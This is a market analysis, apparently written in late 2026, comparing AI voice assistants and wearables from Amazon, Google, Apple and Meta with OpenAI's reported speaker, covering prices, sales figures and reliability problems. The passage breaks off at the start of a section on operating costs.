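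Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in July 2025 that Alexa+ combined more than 70 AI models, some made by Amazon and others, such as Anthropic's Claude, by outside developers. A routing system picks one for each request. Alexa+ carries out actions through what Amazon calls "experts," each of which bundles the instructions and software connections for one kind of task. If someone asks for quieter music and dimmer lights, Alexa+ has to split the request, call the music and lighting software separately, and combine the results in one spoken reply.

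Amazon has since been moving Alexa+ requests from Claude to its own models to cut costs. Business Insider obtained internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026 that show the shift, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026). Amazon can make this change without telling anyone, just as Apple could replace Gemini in Siri.

Alexa+ can reach outside services through software that a company connects, as OpenTable and Uber agreed to do at the launch, or by using a website much as a person would. In Amazon's 2025 example, Alexa+ used the website Thumbtack to find a repairer for a broken oven, arranged the visit and reported back. This is almost exactly what the cook with the plumbing problem wanted. Alexa+ evidently still needs work on multi-step tasks like this. *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant* (Tate, 2026) describes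 a project code-named Moonraker that is meant to handle them better, but Amazon has not released it.

At the Japanese launch in October 2026, an Amazon manager asked Alexa+ on stage to put a raincoat in her shopping cart and book a restaurant table for four. The restaurant was called Alexa Sushi, so the booking was probably staged. The shopping request used Amazon's own store, where Alexa has an advantage that rivals may not be able to copy. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from the store. Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which decides which outside shopping agents to admit, calls them "still not great, nor more convenient."

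### What it costs and where people can get it

Alexa+ costs nothing extra for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video subscription, who can use it on Echo devices, tablets, the Alexa app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). In 2025, Amazon priced it at $19.99 a month for everyone else in the United States. Prime itself cost $14.99 a month at the time, so subscribing to Prime was $5 a month cheaper than paying for Alexa+ alone.

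The difference is larger in Japan, where Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month after a free early-access period but nothing extra with Prime, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Amazon set the Japanese price of Prime at 600 yen a month in 2023. Unless that price has risen a great deal, hardly anyone will buy Alexa+ separately, and its high price serves mainly to make Prime look generous. OpenAI has no delivery service to bundle with its speaker, so it would have to include the assistant in the price of the device, charge for it through a ChatGPT subscription, or give it away.

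The Alexa+ rollout has also been slow for a software update. Early access began in the United States in March 2025 and in Canada that November. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. It reached Japan on October 29, 2026, about 19 months after the first American users got it. A new country can require a new language, local services and some knowledge of local habits, so a company cannot update all its existing devices at once.

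### The new Echo range

Amazon is also selling new hardware for Alexa+. Amazon (2026) announced five products on October 28:

- The Echo Dot, at $99.99, has a built-in hub that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats, and it extends the home's Wi-Fi by up to 1,000 square feet. Its processor, Amazon's own AZ3, filters out background noise and helps detect when people are talking to it.
- The Echo Studio with Home Camera costs $249.99, which is $30 more than the same speaker without a camera. If someone holds up a board game, Alexa can explain the rules. It can also recognize a cereal box and reorder the cereal, or show the room to an owner who is away.
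- The Echo Show 16 is a display with a 16-inch screen and Amazon's Fire TV service.
- The Echo Time is a bedside clock, which Amazon deliberately made without a camera.
- The Alexa Photo Frame shows pictures.

The cheapest device in Amazon's new range costs twice as much as an earlier Echo Dot, which sold for $49.99. OpenAI would still be competing with a company that makes separate devices for the kitchen, the nightstand and the wall.

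### How many people use Alexa

Amazon publishes several large numbers about Alexa, and they count different things.

| Figure | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 600 million | Amazon, February 2025 | Alexa devices sold, whether or not people still use them |
| "Hundreds of millions" | Amazon, October 2026 | Customers using "the new Alexa experiences" |
| More than 400 million | Amazon, October 2026 | People who used Alexa for Shopping within a year |
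| Nearly 30 billion | Amazon Japan, October 2026 | Interactions with Alexa in Japan over three years |
| More than 2.6 billion | Amazon Japan, October 2026 | Smart-home actions in Japan in one year |
| More than 520 million hours | Amazon Japan, October 2026 | Music played through Echo devices in Japan in one year |

None of these figures counts the people who talk to Alexa+ on a speaker. Alexa for Shopping helps people buy things from Amazon, and they can use it without owning an Echo. "New Alexa experiences" could include those shoppers, and if it does, the "hundreds of millions" figure is of little use for estimating how many people use the speakers.

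Amazon also says these customers talk to Alexa two to three times more than before. They may well like it better, but the increase could also come from conversations taking more turns than commands, or from people repeating requests that failed.

At the Japanese launch of Alexa+, an Amazon manager described how people in Japan had used the earlier Alexa, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). They set alarms, checked the weather, played music and switched on the air conditioning. Smart-home actions alone came to about 7 million a day. People mostly use the speakers they already own for small requests like these, which they make without thinking and expect to work.

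At the same event, Gianmaria Visconti, who manages Alexa in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that most AI is designed for one person, who has to take out a phone and open an app. A speaker is available to everyone in the room, including young children and grandparents. This is a good argument for speakers in general, so OpenAI could use it too.

### Gemini on Google's speakers

Google is replacing its old voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini for Home. Early access began in the United States in October 2025, and Google plans to retire Assistant from smart-home devices in August 2027, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* (Keverenge, 2026).

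Gemini for Home answers ordinary requests that start with "Hey Google." A second mode, Gemini Live, is for longer conversations and comes with Google Home Premium, a subscription that started at $10 a month in 2025. An upgrade that began reaching subscribers in late November lets people control a device or set a timer without ending the conversation, which is useful when, for example, they have just asked how long to roast a chicken.

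In July, Google began bringing Gemini Live to its first-generation speakers and displays (Morgan, 2026, *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*). The original Google Home went on sale in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It can support the new assistant because the model runs on Google's servers. This is the best evidence that an old speaker remains useful when the model changes.

But Mohit Agrawal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says in *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* (Herrera, 2026) that most speakers in homes are cheap devices that can't run AI themselves and are "ripe for replacement." Google's update shows that speakers don't have to run AI themselves. A better processor can still help with noise and delay, as Amazon claims for the AZ3, so Agrawal may be right that people will want new speakers even though their old ones still work. If so, OpenAI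 would be entering the market at a good time.

Google's new model for those buyers is the Google Home Speaker. Google announced a price of $99.99 in October 2025 and released the speaker in June 2026. In *Google's new Home Speaker looks very familiar*, Lowe (2026) saw it mainly as a platform for Gemini.

### Apple's HomePod and HomeView

Apple has fewer speakers in homes, which Herrera attributes to its late start, higher prices and the poor performance of the old Siri. The HomePod mini 2, which Apple introduced in October 2026, costs $149. The first HomePod mini originally cost $99, and Apple had already raised that to $129 in June, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini*. The new model needs a later software update to support Siri AI.

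Apple's first home display, the HomeView, went on sale in the United States on November 13 for $299. It has a 7-inch square screen and comes in tabletop and wall-mounted versions. Apple also sells it in Britain, Canada, Australia, India and a few other countries, but not in the EU, where it is withholding Siri AI from iPhones as well.

Apple says the HomeView recognizes up to six people by their faces and shows each person their own calendar and messages. Anyone in the room can ask Siri AI general questions, but it can use a person's messages or act in their apps only if that person has a recent iPhone or iPad. Apple has relatively few speakers in use and is relying on the phones its customers already own to make up for that.

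In *HomeView review*, Snell (2026) called the HomeView fast and kept it in his kitchen. He had used Amazon and Google displays for years and found them slow and badly integrated with his home. He also complained that Amazon kept signing him up for new kinds of marketing. But the HomeView's main screen could only turn a dimmable light on at full brightness. To dim it, he had to open the Home app, find the light and swipe.

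Other reviewers were more critical of the assistant. Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026) summarizes the first reviews as favorable to the hardware and mostly unfavorable to Siri AI, which reviewers found slow and often wrong. Siri AI was still in beta on the HomeView at launch, so it may improve. HomeView owners can use the touchscreen when the assistant fails, but OpenAI is reportedly planning a device without a screen.

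Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Apple was developing a tabletop robot, a display on a motorized arm, for release in 2027. Apple has not announced it.

### Why lights and timers became less reliable

The new assistants are better at conversation, but some early ones were worse at the small requests people make most. Roose wrote that when he asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, something the old Alexa had done for him hundreds of times, it ignored him. He also described an early version that might answer a request for a ten-minute kitchen timer with an essay on the history of kitchen timers. In December 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote that Alexa+ could not reliably run the routine that starts her coffee machine and gave a different reason for failing almost every time.

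Google's users had similar complaints. Morgan (2026) reports in *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* that Google improved how Gemini for Home handled Spotify, lights and broadcast messages in August 2026, but that many people were still unhappy. Google confirmed some of the problems in its update notes. Keverenge reports that until November, Gemini sometimes lost track when people turned the living room lights off and soon asked for them back on. When people asked it to stop the music, it sometimes said nothing was playing.

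These accounts come from individual reviewers, users and a list of repairs, not from controlled tests, so they cannot show how often the assistants fail. But the same kind of request goes wrong across them, and the way language models work explains why.

With fixed commands, the same words produced the same action every time, as long as the microphone picked them up. The software was rigid, but it worked once people learned to say "living room lights" instead of "the lamps."

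A language model can get the same request wrong in more ways than a command matcher can. It generates its output one piece at a time, often with some randomness, so identical requests can lead to different results. To switch off a lamp, it has to choose the right function, device and setting, all in the exact format that the lamp's software accepts. It may also generate a reply such as "nothing is playing" without first checking the speaker. It usually takes longer, too, because it does far more computing.

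Small error rates add up. Suppose the model gets each of those three choices right 99% of the time:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

About 3% of requests would fail, so a household that makes 20 requests a day would have about four failures a week, enough for people to notice and complain. Across Japan's 2.6 billion smart-home actions a year, each additional percentage point of failures would mean another 26 million times that a light, heater or air conditioner didn't respond properly.

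The companies have responded partly by using the language model less. The Business Insider documents describe Amazon storing the answers to repeated requests instead of generating them again, and making more of Alexa+'s responses deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same result. Millions of people say "turn off the lights" in nearly the same words, and the reply does not need to be generated each time. In effect, Amazon has restored part of the system that Alexa+ replaced and kept the language model for requests that need it. These changes also save money.

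Google finished speeding up common smart-home commands for all early-access users in November and fixed the lights and music bugs. Keverenge notes that some users have begun to warm to Gemini as a result. These improvements took Google about a year from the start of early access, despite its leading model and long experience with home devices. OpenAI has a leading model but lacks that experience, and a speaker that answers questions brilliantly will still annoy its owner if it fails to turn off a light.

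### What the installed base is worth

A company that already has speakers in people's homes can cheaply get their owners to try a new assistant, because they don't have to visit a shop, spend $300 or find a free socket. If the assistant is bad at first, owners usually keep the speaker, and the company can try again with the next update, as Google has been doing for a year. A customer who is disappointed with a new OpenAI speaker may return it within a month.

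Someone who has named 15 lights, linked a music account and written a bedtime routine for the children on one of these speakers would also have to redo much of that work on another company's device. This may do more to keep customers with Amazon and Google than the quality of their assistants does.

Despite Alexa's large installed base, people still used Echo speakers mainly for music, timers and lights when ChatGPT appeared, eight years after Amazon began selling them. ChatGPT became the assistant people turned to for difficult questions, without a speaker of its own. Having speakers in homes was little advantage while the assistant could do so little there. It may be a bigger advantage now that Alexa+ and Gemini can hold a conversation, but Amazon's usage figures are too vague to show how much bigger.

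Existing customers also limit what Amazon and Google can change. They bought a speaker that set timers and turned off lights, and they would be justifiably angry if an update made it worse at those tasks. OpenAI has no existing speaker users whose routines it could disrupt, but its first buyers will compare its speaker with the one it replaces.

### How OpenAI's speaker would compare

The table sets OpenAI's speaker, as the press has described it, beside products that people can buy now. Prices are for the United States.

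| Product | Price | Sensors | Assistant and services | Smart-home support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's speaker (reported) | $300 to $400 according to Bloomberg; $200 to $300 in other reports | Microphones, possibly a camera | ChatGPT and Dots, which can reach more than 4,000 apps | Would control appliances; details unknown |
| Amazon Echo Dot | $99.99 | Microphones | Alexa+, Amazon's store, partner services | Built-in hub |
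| Amazon Echo Studio with Home Camera | $249.99 | Microphones and a camera | Same as the Echo Dot | Works with Alexa-compatible devices |
| Google Home Speaker | $99.99 when announced | Microphones | Gemini, plus Gemini Live for subscribers | Works with Google Home |
| Apple HomePod mini 2 | $149 | Microphones | Siri, with Siri AI to follow | Works with Apple Home |
| Apple HomeView | $299 | Microphones, a camera and a touchscreen | Siri AI, FaceTime, some iPhone apps | Works with Apple Home |

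If the price Bloomberg reported is right, one OpenAI speaker would cost as much as three or four Echo Dots. Portability would presumably be OpenAI's justification for the higher price, but someone with an Echo Dot in each room doesn't need to carry a speaker around the house.

Amazon's Echo Studio with Home Camera is the closest match to the camera-equipped OpenAI speaker that The Information described in February. It sells for $50 to $150 less than Bloomberg expects OpenAI to charge, so the camera alone will not justify OpenAI's price. The moving parts in OpenAI's speaker would be new, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they would make it more useful or only more charming.

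OpenAI's best chance is in services, because Dots can already handle long tasks while Amazon is reportedly still developing Moonraker. A household that wants its speaker to sort out a billing mistake might reasonably pay more for OpenAI's. Shopping is less certain because Amazon could block Dots from its store, as it did Muse. The speaker then could not reorder cereal from the shop where many people buy it.

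OpenAI could build smart-home support faster now than it once could have. Matter, a standard that Amazon, Google and Apple all support, lets the same lamp or lock work with several companies' systems. By adopting it, OpenAI could control many devices without making a separate agreement with each manufacturer. Google improved its own Matter support in November, according to *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* (Morgan, 2026).

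A portable speaker would be an awkward smart-home hub, though. Some lights and sensors do not use Wi-Fi and need a hub that stays powered and within radio range. A battery-powered speaker may run down or go out of range if someone takes it into the garden. OpenAI could put the hub in a charging base or rely on one the household already owns, which in many homes would be an Echo.

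## Glasses and pocket devices from Meta, Google and Apple

Meta's devices are the closest existing test of OpenAI's plan. Like OpenAI, Meta trains its own models but reaches most people through apps on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* describes Facebook's decision to rename itself Meta as an attempt to create a platform it could control. When the metaverse did not become that platform, Meta moved its investment to smart glasses. It has sold them for five years, and in December 2026 it added a pocket device meant mainly to connect people to Muse, its AI agent.

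### How the glasses became an AI device

Meta's first pair, Ray-Ban Stories, went on sale in September 2021 for $299. They had two cameras in the frame and small speakers in the arms, and people bought them to take photos, play music and make calls without getting out a phone. The voice assistant could start a recording, but it could not answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs and that only about 27,000 people were using them each month.

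The second model, Ray-Ban Meta, followed in October 2023 with a better camera and sound. The bigger change came in April 2024, when a software update gave owners in the United States and Canada an assistant that could interpret images. For example, a wearer can look at an Italian menu and ask what a dish contains. The glasses take a photo and send it through an app on the wearer's phone to Meta's servers, and the answer plays through the glasses' speakers.

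In 2026, Meta replaced the model behind its glasses' assistant with Muse Spark. According to Meta, its own-brand glasses launched with the model, and Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in the United States and Canada also received it. The assistant can translate conversations in 20 languages, and Meta is adding spoken walking directions. As with Amazon's and Google's old speakers, the hardware gains new uses when the model on the server changes.

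At every stage, people who did not care about AI could ignore the assistant and use Meta's glasses as sunglasses, headphones and a camera. OpenAI's reported speaker would also play music, but most of its likely buyers already own something that does, so the assistant would have to be the main reason to buy it.

Meta's glasses still need a phone. Their assistant works through Meta's app, so it is subject to Apple's and Google's limits on outside apps, even though Meta controls the glasses' camera, microphones and button.

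### The 2026 range and EssilorLuxottica

The cheapest pair, Meta Glasses, starts at $299. It comes in three frame styles, and Meta sells it in 17 countries. Meta says the battery lasts more than eight hours and the charging case adds up to 40 more. The camera must be off for most of that time to save power.

In September 2026, Meta announced a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses with six microphones and an extra hour of battery life. It also announced two Ray-Ban styles without cameras, starting at $349. That is $50 more than Meta's own-brand glasses with a camera, so buyers pay more for the Ray-Ban name than for the camera. Techsponential thinks Meta started developing the camera-free glasses to make a lighter, cheaper product, well before the backlash against people filming strangers.

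Meta Ray-Ban Display, the top model in the range, cost $799 when it launched in 2025. It shows text and images in one lens, and the wearer controls it with a wristband that detects muscle signals. It was sold out for most of its first year, but Meta has not published how many pairs it made, so the shortage is weak evidence of demand. Techsponential's analyst mostly left his pair in a drawer because Meta could not fit it with the progressive lenses he needs.

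Prescriptions are one reason Meta works with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. EssilorLuxottica supplies the frames and lenses, while Meta supplies the software and much of the electronics. EssilorLuxottica also owns the chains LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut. People can try on a pair at either chain and have their eyes tested at LensCrafters. The two companies also developed Meta Glasses together, though the product carries only Meta's name. Owners can have their own optician add prescription lenses later without losing the warranty.

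OpenAI has a famous designer but no partner that sells eyewear. If it releases glasses in 2028, it will need one, and EssilorLuxottica is already working with Meta.

### How many Meta has sold

The available figures are reported revenue, outside estimates and internal targets, and only some of them count glasses. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported in October that third-quarter revenue from wearables, which include its Nuance Audio hearing glasses, grew 20% at constant exchange rates. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) adds estimates from the research firm Omdia for the first half of the year. The targets come from an internal memo by Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables. The Information obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses, and enterprise wearables strategy* summarizes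 it.

| Figure | Period | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7 million Meta-powered glasses sold | 2025 | Company figure, from EssilorLuxottica |
| 4.2 million AI glasses shipped by all companies, up 127% | First half of 2026 | Omdia estimate |
| 3.4 million of those shipped by Meta, a share of 81.3% | First half of 2026 | Omdia estimate |
| €486 million in wearables revenue, up from €402 million | Third quarter of 2026 | Company figure, from EssilorLuxottica, including Nuance Audio |
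| 10 million wearables sold | Second half of 2026 | Meta's internal target, leaked |
| 6.8 million monthly users | End of 2026 | Meta's internal target, leaked |

Meta leads the market, and its sales have grown quickly from the roughly 2 million pairs that EssilorLuxottica sold in 2023 and 2024 combined. But the market is still small compared with the phone market. At 7 million pairs a year, Meta would need about 14 years to sell the 100 million devices that Altman hopes to ship.

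Himel's target of 10 million looks wildly ambitious next to the 3.4 million pairs that Meta shipped in the first half. It looks more reasonable after allowing for the season. Omdia's growth rate implies that all companies together shipped about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If EssilorLuxottica's annual total is right, at least 5.15 million of Meta's pairs must then have sold in the second half, which included both new models and Christmas. That is 2.8 times the first-half figure. The same pattern in 2026 would give:

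3.4 million × 2.8 ≈ 9.5 million.

This calculation is rough because it combines one company's sales with an analyst's estimate of shipments, but it suggests that Himel was asking Meta to slightly exceed the previous year's pattern.

The third-quarter results make even that unlikely. To go from 5.15 million to 10 million, Meta has to sell 94% more wearables than a year earlier, but EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue grew by only 20%. Cheaper models could explain part of the difference. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta started at $379, so a buyer who chose $299 Meta Glasses instead paid 21% less. If the average price fell by that much, revenue growth of 20% would mean about 52% more pairs. If unit sales grew by 20% to 52% over the whole half-year, Meta would sell about 6 million to 8 million.

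Meta could do better than this in the holiday season, with new Ray-Bans and more stock of the Display model. EssilorLuxottica's revenue may also exclude some of the glasses that Meta sells itself. The evidence suggests Meta missing the target, but neither company has published a unit count for the second half that would confirm it.

Reuters reported that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses had slowed from earlier in the year and that ordinary eyewear drove EssilorLuxottica's growth (KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*). The shares rose 14% in a day, evidently because investors were relieved about the ordinary eyewear. Wearables brought in only 6.5% of the company's revenue that quarter.

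### How much owners use the AI

Sales figures do not show whether people talk to the assistant in their glasses. Neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica has published how owners divide their time between the assistant, the camera and the speakers, the data that would matter most to OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says daily use of its AI glasses tripled in a year. But unit sales were growing at a similar rate, so total use could have tripled without any owner using the glasses more. Wearing them to listen to music might also count as use.

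The memo's target of 6.8 million monthly users by the end of the year is more informative. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, and Omdia estimates that it shipped 3.4 million in the first half of 2026. If Meta sells another 7 million in the second half and meets the user target, its monthly users will equal about 39% of the pairs sold since the start of 2025. The share of owners who keep using their glasses should be higher, because some people own two pairs and some of the newest pairs will still be in shops or unopened gifts. That would be a great improvement on Ray-Ban Stories, for which the figure was below 10%, but it would also mean that many buyers had stopped using their glasses. A monthly user may also never speak to the assistant.

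Two reviewers favor the older functions. Techsponential's analyst uses his camera-equipped pair mostly for podcasts, and also for phone calls because one microphone sits in the nosepiece, close to his mouth. In *First impressions*, Baklajyan recommends the $299 glasses for taking pictures and listening to audio, but advises people who want them for the AI to wait until Muse Spark has been shown to work well in daily use. This is a small sample, but it fits Meta's decision to sell glasses without cameras, which can still answer questions but cannot identify what the wearer is looking at.

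Meta wants the assistant to do more. It has previewed Muse on its glasses, which would let wearers give the assistant an errand while walking. Himel's memo also describes "supersensing" glasses that keep their cameras and sensors running for hours, so that the assistant could remind wearers that they had forgotten their keys. That would be a strong reason to wear an AI device, because a phone in a pocket cannot see what its owner has left behind. The glasses would need sensing that uses far less power than ordinary video, a bigger battery, or both.

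So far, Meta has shown that people will buy attractive glasses with a camera and speakers, and that it can then give those buyers a new assistant at little extra cost, but not that people buy the glasses for the assistant. OpenAI would have the harder task of selling a device to people because they already like its AI.

### Muse Charm

Meta opened US orders for its Muse Charm device on December 1, 2026, and launched it two days later, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). It costs $299. People can buy it at Meta's own shops or by asking the Muse agent, which places the order in the chat, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026).

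The Charm looks like a digital keychain. Its 2-inch touchscreen mostly displays an animated character that represents the owner's agent. The owner presses a side button, which checks their fingerprint, and then speaks. Muse can take notes in a meeting, watch a price, set a reminder or work on a longer task in the background. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) lists a 5-megapixel front camera and a 9-megapixel back camera, which take pictures only when the owner asks or taps the screen. The owner might show the Charm an empty jar and ask Muse to add the product to a shopping list.

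Unlike the glasses, the Charm has its own 5G connection and needs an iPhone or Android phone only for the initial setup. The price includes 12 months of cellular service from Verizon, after which the owner has to pay for a plan. Meta has not announced what the plan will cost, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026).

This design solves some problems a screenless speaker would have. The agent uses the fingerprint to determine whose accounts it may open, and the screen lets the owner check a purchase before approving it. Meta also controls the button, so pressing it opens Muse instead of Siri.

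Through the Charm, Muse can use accounts and services that the owner has connected, but not everything on the phone. An iMessage group chat, for example, remains on the iPhone.

Two former Apple designers led the Charm project. Alan Dye became Meta's chief design officer after years running Apple's interface design, and Billy Sorrentino runs the studio that made the Charm. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) reports that the studio's first hires started in February 2026 and that it intends to stay below 20 designers. The studio turned a 3D-printed experiment into a product in less than a year. If OpenAI's first device arrives in 2027, its much larger hardware group will have taken more than a year and a half from the announcement of the io purchase. But Meta could draw on years of experience with glasses and headsets, and OpenAI may be attempting a more complicated device with moving parts.

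The Charm does not appear to be the AI pendant in Himel's memo, which Meta planned to start testing internally in spring 2027. *Meta is Reportedly Creating a New AI Wearable* (Shibu, 2026) describes a pendant that would hang around the neck, stay on all the time and record speech that its owner could search later, whereas the Charm activates only when its user presses a button. Meta could be developing both, or could have changed its mind about which to sell first.

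### The first verdicts

The Charm has been on sale for only a few days, so most early coverage is about whether the idea makes sense. Gizchina's writer found it an interesting experiment but doubted that everyone needs a separate device to talk to an assistant, since most of its features could work on a phone. He considered the 5G connection its greatest strength. TechSpot noted that the Charm is small enough to lose, which is why Meta sells straps and cases for attaching it to a bag or keys. Josh Rubin of Cool Hunting began carrying one after interviewing the designers on November 30, to see whether it could be useful without access to his data. That is a hard test because the agent depends on its owner's accounts.

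Meta argues that Muse will be there "even when you're away from your phone or computer" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Muse Charm launches in the US*). Hutchinson sees some value in being able to hand over a task as soon as one thinks of it. But most adults are seldom far from their phones, so the Charm will help them mainly if pressing its button is a big enough improvement on unlocking a phone and opening an app, which takes perhaps five seconds.

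### Why the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1 failed

In April 2024, the startups Humane and Rabbit each sold a device with an assistant that they promised would spare people from using apps. Humane, whose founders had worked at Apple and whose investors included Altman, made the AI Pin, which clipped onto clothing. Rabbit made the r1, an orange handheld box with a scroll wheel.

| | Humane AI Pin | Rabbit r1 | Muse Charm |
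|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $699 | $199 | $299 |
| Mobile service | $24 a month | Owner buys a SIM card, or uses Wi-Fi | Free for 12 months, then an unknown price |
| Display | Laser projection onto the palm | 2.9-inch touchscreen | 2-inch touchscreen |
| Starting a request | Touchpad | Button | Button with fingerprint sensor |
| Cameras | One | One, which rotates | Two |
| Battery | A few hours, with spare batteries | A few hours at launch | Up to 24 hours, according to Meta |
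| Works without a phone nearby | Yes | Yes | Yes, after setup |
| Same assistant as a phone app | No | No, at launch | Yes |

The Pin often took several seconds to answer, sometimes overheated, and could not set a timer at launch. Its laser projection was hard to read in daylight. It had its own phone number, so it did not receive texts sent to the owner's usual number. The Pin and its first year of service cost $987, and owners still needed a phone. The Verge reported that by the summer of 2024, customers were returning Pins faster than Humane was selling them. HP bought much of the company for $116 million in February 2025, and the Pin lost its connection to Humane's servers ten days after the announcement.

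The r1 was cheaper, and about 100,000 people bought one. Rabbit had said that its "large action model" would learn to use apps as a person does, but at launch the device worked with only four outside services, and did so unreliably. People also managed to run its software on an ordinary Android phone, which raised the question of why they needed a separate device. In September 2024, press reports said about 5,000 people used the r1 daily. Rabbit kept improving the software, but by then most buyers had stopped using the device.

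Of these causes, the weakness of the models has changed most. In 2024, Rabbit promised something no model could do well. Agents such as Muse can now do much of it, though not reliably. Delays have also shrunk, from several seconds to about one second for the better voice systems.

Batteries have improved much less, and Meta has mostly avoided the problem by making the Charm do less. It has no laser, does not listen or film all day, and runs its AI in the cloud. No independent test has yet confirmed the 24-hour battery life, which surely depends on long idle periods.

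Meta also already has an audience for its assistant. People had to buy a device from Humane or Rabbit before they could try its assistant, whereas Muse was already the most popular app in Apple's App Store in September, according to Techsponential. Meta says millions of people use Muse. If it has 5 million users, one in 50 would have to buy a Charm to match the r1's sales. OpenAI would have the same advantage, with a far larger audience.

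Meta is in no danger of closing as Humane did, but it can still abandon a product. In December 2025 it bought Limitless, which made a clip-on recorder called Pendant, and stopped selling the device. Limitless had once sold 10,000 Pendants in 24 hours. Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless* took the closure as a sign that the category was dead. It also cited Friend, a startup whose pendant had brought in only $348,000 by September 2025, before the company turned to a web chatbot. Meta's return to the category a year later suggests that Sacra dismissed it too early, or that Meta did not learn enough from the startup it bought.

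The phone remains the biggest obstacle, and it has become harder to compete with since 2024. Humane could claim that its assistant did something an iPhone did not. Muse is free for most uses on the phone, so Charm buyers are paying $299 for quicker access to an agent they already have. A ChatGPT device would have to justify its price in the same way.

### Google's Android XR glasses

Unlike Meta, Google is starting with the phone and adding glasses. Its operating system for headsets and glasses, Android XR, uses Gemini as the assistant. The first Android XR product, Samsung's Galaxy XR headset, went on sale in October 2025 for $1,799. It covers the eyes, which makes it impractical to wear in public, so it does not compete directly with Meta's Ray-Bans.

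Google has announced smart glasses with Samsung and Qualcomm, and it has been working on frames with the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. It has described two kinds, one with cameras, microphones and speakers and another that adds a small display. It has also developed glasses with the Chinese company XREAL that connect by cable to a pocket-sized computer and are meant for watching films and working on large virtual screens.

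Google planned to release the Samsung glasses in the fall of 2026. In late October, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expected Gemini glasses by the end of the year and thought the launch gave EssilorLuxottica good reason to be cautious about its holiday sales. They also saw the possible disruption of ordinary eyewear by smart glasses as a threat to the company. If Google postpones the launch to 2027, Meta will have another Christmas with little competition.

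Google's advantage comes from owning Android. An app can run on the phone and use the glasses for sound, a small display or the camera, so developers do not have to create a separate product for a few million users. Gemini's access to the phone would also carry over to the glasses, so it could tell someone walking through an airport, without being asked, that their gate had changed. Meta's assistant can read a departure board through the glasses' camera, but it does not have the same access to the phone. Google has said its glasses will also work with iPhones, where it will face Apple's restrictions, as Meta does.

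In Europe, the Commission's decision on Android should reduce this advantage from August 2027, because it applies to Meta's assistant as well as OpenAI's. Google also has to overcome the reputation of Google Glass, which it began selling to early testers for $1,500 in 2013 and stopped selling to consumers in 2015. Glass made its wearers look odd and upset people around them. Google is working with eyewear brands this time, which should at least help with the glasses' appearance.

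### What Apple is reported to be developing

Apple has not announced any AI glasses. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple was speeding up work on glasses, a pendant and AirPods with cameras, all wearables for Siri. In September, Techsponential reviewed the competition and described Apple's wearables as still "behind closed doors."

According to Bloomberg, Apple's glasses would have no display. One camera would take photos and videos, and another would help Siri interpret the wearer's surroundings. Apple planned to design the frames without a partner such as Ray-Ban and to release the glasses in 2027. The cameras in the AirPods would be low-resolution because they would supply information to Siri rather than take pictures. The pendant, about the size of an AirTag, would clip onto clothing or hang from a necklace.

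The pendant sounds like the Humane AI Pin, but it would rely on the iPhone for much of its computing. That makes it less ambitious but probably better. It could be smaller than the Pin, run cooler, need no separate mobile plan, and work with the messages and apps its owner already uses. Buyers who disliked it would be giving up only a phone accessory.

| Product | Companies | Status in early December 2026 |
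|---|---|---|
| Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses | Meta, EssilorLuxottica | On sale |
| Muse Charm | Meta | On sale in the United States |
| Galaxy XR headset | Google, Samsung, Qualcomm | On sale |
| Gemini glasses | Google, Samsung, Qualcomm | Announced, with a launch planned for 2026 |
| Wired Android XR glasses | Google, XREAL | Announced |
| "Supersensing" glasses and AI pendant | Meta | Reported from a leaked memo |
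| Glasses, camera AirPods and pendant | Apple | Reported by Bloomberg |

The AirPods could be the hardest Apple product for OpenAI to compete with. Millions of people already wear a pair for hours a day and replace it every few years, so they might get cameras without deciding to buy an AI device. To sell them its rumored earbuds, OpenAI would have to persuade them to give up easy pairing with their iPhones. Apple would be weaker in the European Union, where iPhones do not have Siri AI. Unless that changes, the new AirPods will rely on the old Siri there to interpret what their cameras capture.

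## What an AI device costs to sell and keep running

A company that sells a kettle has few further expenses unless the kettle breaks. A company that sells an AI speaker pays for computing whenever the owner talks to it, for as long as the speaker stays in use. The profit on one device over its life is therefore:

price − cost of making and selling it + months of use × (monthly income − monthly cost)

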